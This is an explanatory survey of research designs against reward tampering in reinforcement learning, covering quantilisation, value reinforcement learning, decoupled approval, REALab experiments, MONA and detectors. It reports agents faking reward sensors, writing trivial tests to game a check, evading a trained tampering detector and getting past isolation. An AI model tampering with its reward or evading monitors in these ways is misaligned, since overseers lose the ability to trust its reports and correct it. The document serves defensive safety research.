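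Everitt and colleagues compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with a quantilising agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, where both rewards were 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, the Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and an intended reward of 0.009. The quantilising agent, with a threshold of 0.8, averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and an intended reward of 0.765.

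With only one goal tile, the quantilising agent's intended reward fell to 0.049. An even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile should have given about 0.45, so the simulated agent may not have followed the idealised rule exactly. A threshold of 0.2 raised the reward to 0.378, but results still depended heavily on chance and varied widely from run to run.

The method is harder to apply when an agent has to keep moving to earn reward. It must then choose among policies instead of states, and a thousand high-scoring policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues solve this in theory by choosing among policies that earn their reward in different states, but their procedure evaluates every possible policy, which they say makes it impractical. A delusion box would add another difficulty because it could produce countless different scenes that all give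 the maximum reward, so tampering might make up most of the high-scoring options.

### Treating reward as evidence

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses its reward to learn an unknown utility function. The agent begins with a probability C(*u*) for each candidate utility function *u*. After an action, it updates these probabilities using the reward it receives, then uses the updated probabilities to value the resulting state.

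This alone does not stop the agent from faking its reward. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. If the program loses and makes its sensor report a reward of 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The program predicts that it will become certain of that function, so it values the plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, this kind of agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

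The restriction compares two predictions. B(*r*|*s*) is the probability that the agent will receive reward *r* in state *s*, and C(*r*|*s*) is the probability that the true utility function assigns *r* to that state. The agent may take an action only if

B(*r*|*s*) = C(*r*|*s*)

for every reward and every state to which the action might lead. The chess program expects its altered sensor to report 1 with certainty, but it gives only a 1/3 probability to a loss really being worth 1. The rule therefore excludes the plan.

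For every permitted action, the agent's average expectation of what it will later believe about the utility function equals what it believes now. The value of an action then simplifies to

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s*|*a*) · C(*u*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all states and utility functions.

Losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Similarly, a person should change their estimate of whether there is milk in the fridge when they see the milk, not when they decide to look.

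The agent identifies the forbidden actions by comparing its two predictions, so designers don't need to list every way to tamper with a sensor. They do have to ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest doing this by calculating C from B in a few states where designers are sure that nothing has altered the reward. Designers must therefore still judge what counts as tampering, but only in those states.

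The simulation had 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four kinds of sensor. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always reported −3, and one always reported 3. With ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough to work out C. An ordinary agent always chose the sensor that reported only 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the restricted agent to choose only the accurate sensor.

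The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The rule may also be too strict for real equipment, since it would forbid every action if each carried a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the sensor. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and ask whether a version that only has to hold on average would work. The rule also doesn't help if a candidate utility function directly assigns higher utility to states with an altered sensor.

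### Approval of actions not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) decouples feedback about actions instead of states. A supervisor rates how good an action would be in the current situation, considering its later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and only that rating changes the policy.

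In a small example of theirs, the supervisor gives work a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent does each half the time, it receives these average ratings:

| What the agent asks about | Average rating of work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action it carries out | 1 | 10 |
| An independently chosen action | 6 | 5 |

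Decoupling doesn't prevent the tampering from inflating ratings. It spreads the inflation evenly over both questions, so training still favours work.

For a policy gradient method like REINFORCE, the proof takes one line. If δ(*k*) is the honest rating of action *k* and *c* is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) · ∇ log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ(*k*) · ∇ log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇ log π(*k*|*s*)].

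The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the update is the same on average as with honest ratings.

The proof requires *c* to be independent of the question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. For instance, an agent might persuade a supervisor to rate persuasion highly. If tampering in the example added 10 to ratings only when the question was about tampering, its average rating would be 10 times the probability that the agent tampers. Training would favour work as long as that probability stayed below 10%, so an agent that starts with little tendency to tamper may still be safe.

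Independent choices at each step are not always enough for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. If the policy favours tampering for a while, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so inflated ratings coincide with questions about tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions the agent rarely asks about. In the small example, the corrected method favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none without decoupling.

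### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test in REALab, a simulated 3D world described in *REALab* (Kumar et al., 2020). The agent's feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in the same world as the agent. Each register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes the number the agent receives. Pushing one block changes the agent's feedback for the next step, while pushing the other changes all its later feedback.

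In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and collects a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They averaged their results over two training runs and evaluated the trained agents on 5,000 episodes.

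| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

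The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often, although it received no penalty for tampering.

These results depend on a very capable supervisor. The ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would give far fewer ratings, and decoupling makes each one harder to give because the supervisor never sees the results of the action being judged.

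REALab's designers acknowledge that it also offers fewer ways to tamper than the real world. Its registers are less closely tied to the task than people are to a real assistant's work, which makes tampering less likely. Success in REALab is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a design is safe.

### Short horizons

The agents that used approval without decoupling already tampered much less than the standard agent. They maximised approval one step at a time, so they had no reason to prepare for later tampering. Each gathered apples until its route brought it close to a register, threw the register to raise its feedback, and went back to the apples. Whether a short horizon is enough therefore depends on how often an agent gets a chance to tamper while doing its job, and on what counts as one action. If a single action is an instruction such as "reorganise the server", it may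 include a whole sequence of tampering.

Michael Cohen's boxed myopic agent combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who rewards it, and it values only the reward it receives in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so events outside can't increase the reward the agent is working for, and it has no motive to gain money or power there. This works only if the room is sealed and the agent learns that outside events can't affect its current reward. Inside the room, the agent may still deceive the operator or interfere with the device that records the reward.

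*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The supervisor rewards each step according to how useful it seems for the future, but training never strengthens a step because of the rewards that follow it.

One setting in the MONA paper is test-driven development, in which an agent writes tests first and then a program that has to pass them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor rates thorough tests 0.6 and trivial ones 0.3. The program then earns 1 if it passes, which it does 60% of the time with thorough tests and always with trivial ones. An agent that maximises the total expects 1.2 from thorough tests and 1.3 from trivial ones, so it writes trivial tests. Under MONA, only the rating affects how the agent learns to write tests, so it writes thorough ones, even if the supervisor doesn't realise that trivial tests are part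 of a plan to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a loan application setting and grid worlds, and conclude that it can mitigate reward hacking that takes several steps. It does not protect against a trick that fits into one step. The supervisor must also rate each step before its results are known. If the supervisor waited to see whether the program passed and then rated the tests accordingly, the agent would again have an incentive to write trivial tests.

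The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good long-term plan from its success alone. A chess program trained this way would sacrifice its queen only if the supervisor could see the point of doing so. In REALab, the decoupled policy gradient agent earned about 7% less than the agent with secure rewards. The gap would probably be larger on harder tasks, since the REALab supervisor already knew how to do the task well.

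### Sensors, isolation and penalties

Some simpler measures leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Designers could give the reward function several cameras and use the majority reading. If each of three cameras independently had a 10% chance of failing, at least two would fail together only 2.8% of the time. But an agent that tampers deliberately doesn't produce independent failures. It looks for something that fools two cameras at once, such as a convincing replica, or alters the program that computes the majority. Using different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a scale, makes it harder to find one trick that fools them all.

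Isolating the reward process makes tampering harder but doesn't reduce what the agent would gain from it. In REALab, designers can put registers in places that are hard to reach. Everitt and colleagues expect isolation and encryption to fail eventually as agents become more capable. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another. Still, a barrier helps against an agent that hasn't yet found a way around it, and it may give people time to notice an attempt.

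Designers can sometimes disconnect a measurement from the reward, as Africa and Ting did when they ignored their models' self-assigned grades in training. This works when another measure of success exists.

A penalty for tampering, such as Metoyer's for each press of the reset, requires a way to detect it. A penalty *c* deters an agent if *p* · *c* exceeds the gain from tampering, where *p* is the probability of detection. For a gain of 0.4 and a detection rate of 90%, a penalty of 0.45 is enough. If the agent finds a method that the detector catches only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 40. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest agent would then lose more than 0.4 per step on average.

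The REALab detector failed in this way. Uesato and colleagues trained it on labelled examples, used its output as a penalty, and ended any episode in which it was more than 50% confident of tampering. It caught all the tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A detector may be more useful for deciding whether to release an agent than for training it, because the agent receives no reward for evading it.

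### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects | What it assumes | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function, but not its inputs | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Causal diagrams and a worked grid example |
| Belief-based rewards | The inputs to the reward function | The agent's beliefs represent the task, and the function reads them correctly | Causal diagrams and worked examples |
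| Reports from other states | Knowledge of the intended reward | Few corrupt states, and an agent that knows where it is | Proof |
| Quantilisation | Average performance when some rewards are false | Good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones | Proof and a 25-tile grid |
| Value reinforcement learning | The evidence about the utility function | Accurate predictions and some states known to be sound | Proof for one action and a 20-state simulation |
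| Decoupled approval | The ratings that train the policy | An accurate supervisor, and tampering that affects all questions equally | Proof, small examples and REALab |
| Boxed myopic agent | The world outside the room | A sealed room and a correctly learned model of it | Theory |
| MONA | Each step's training from later tampering | A supervisor who can judge a step in advance | Coding, loan application and grid settings |
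| Several sensors | The reward function's inputs | No trick fools most of them | The majority proof covers independent reports |
| Isolation | Whatever lies behind the barrier | The agent can't get through | Available in REALab |
| Penalty for tampering | The reward process, where detection works | Detection that the agent can't evade | Worked in DoorKey and failed in REALab |

Designers can combine many of these measures. Everitt and colleagues suggest pairing current-reward-function optimisation with belief-based rewards, which would address tampering with both the reward function and its inputs. Uesato and colleagues recommend using a detector together with decoupled approval, so that training penalises the tampering the detector catches and doesn't favour the tampering it misses.

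Combining designs adds little when they rely on the same assumption. Decoupled approval and MONA both need a supervisor who can tell in advance which actions are good. If an agent's plans become too complicated for the supervisor to judge, both designs will train the agent on inaccurate ratings, even if it never tampers with them.
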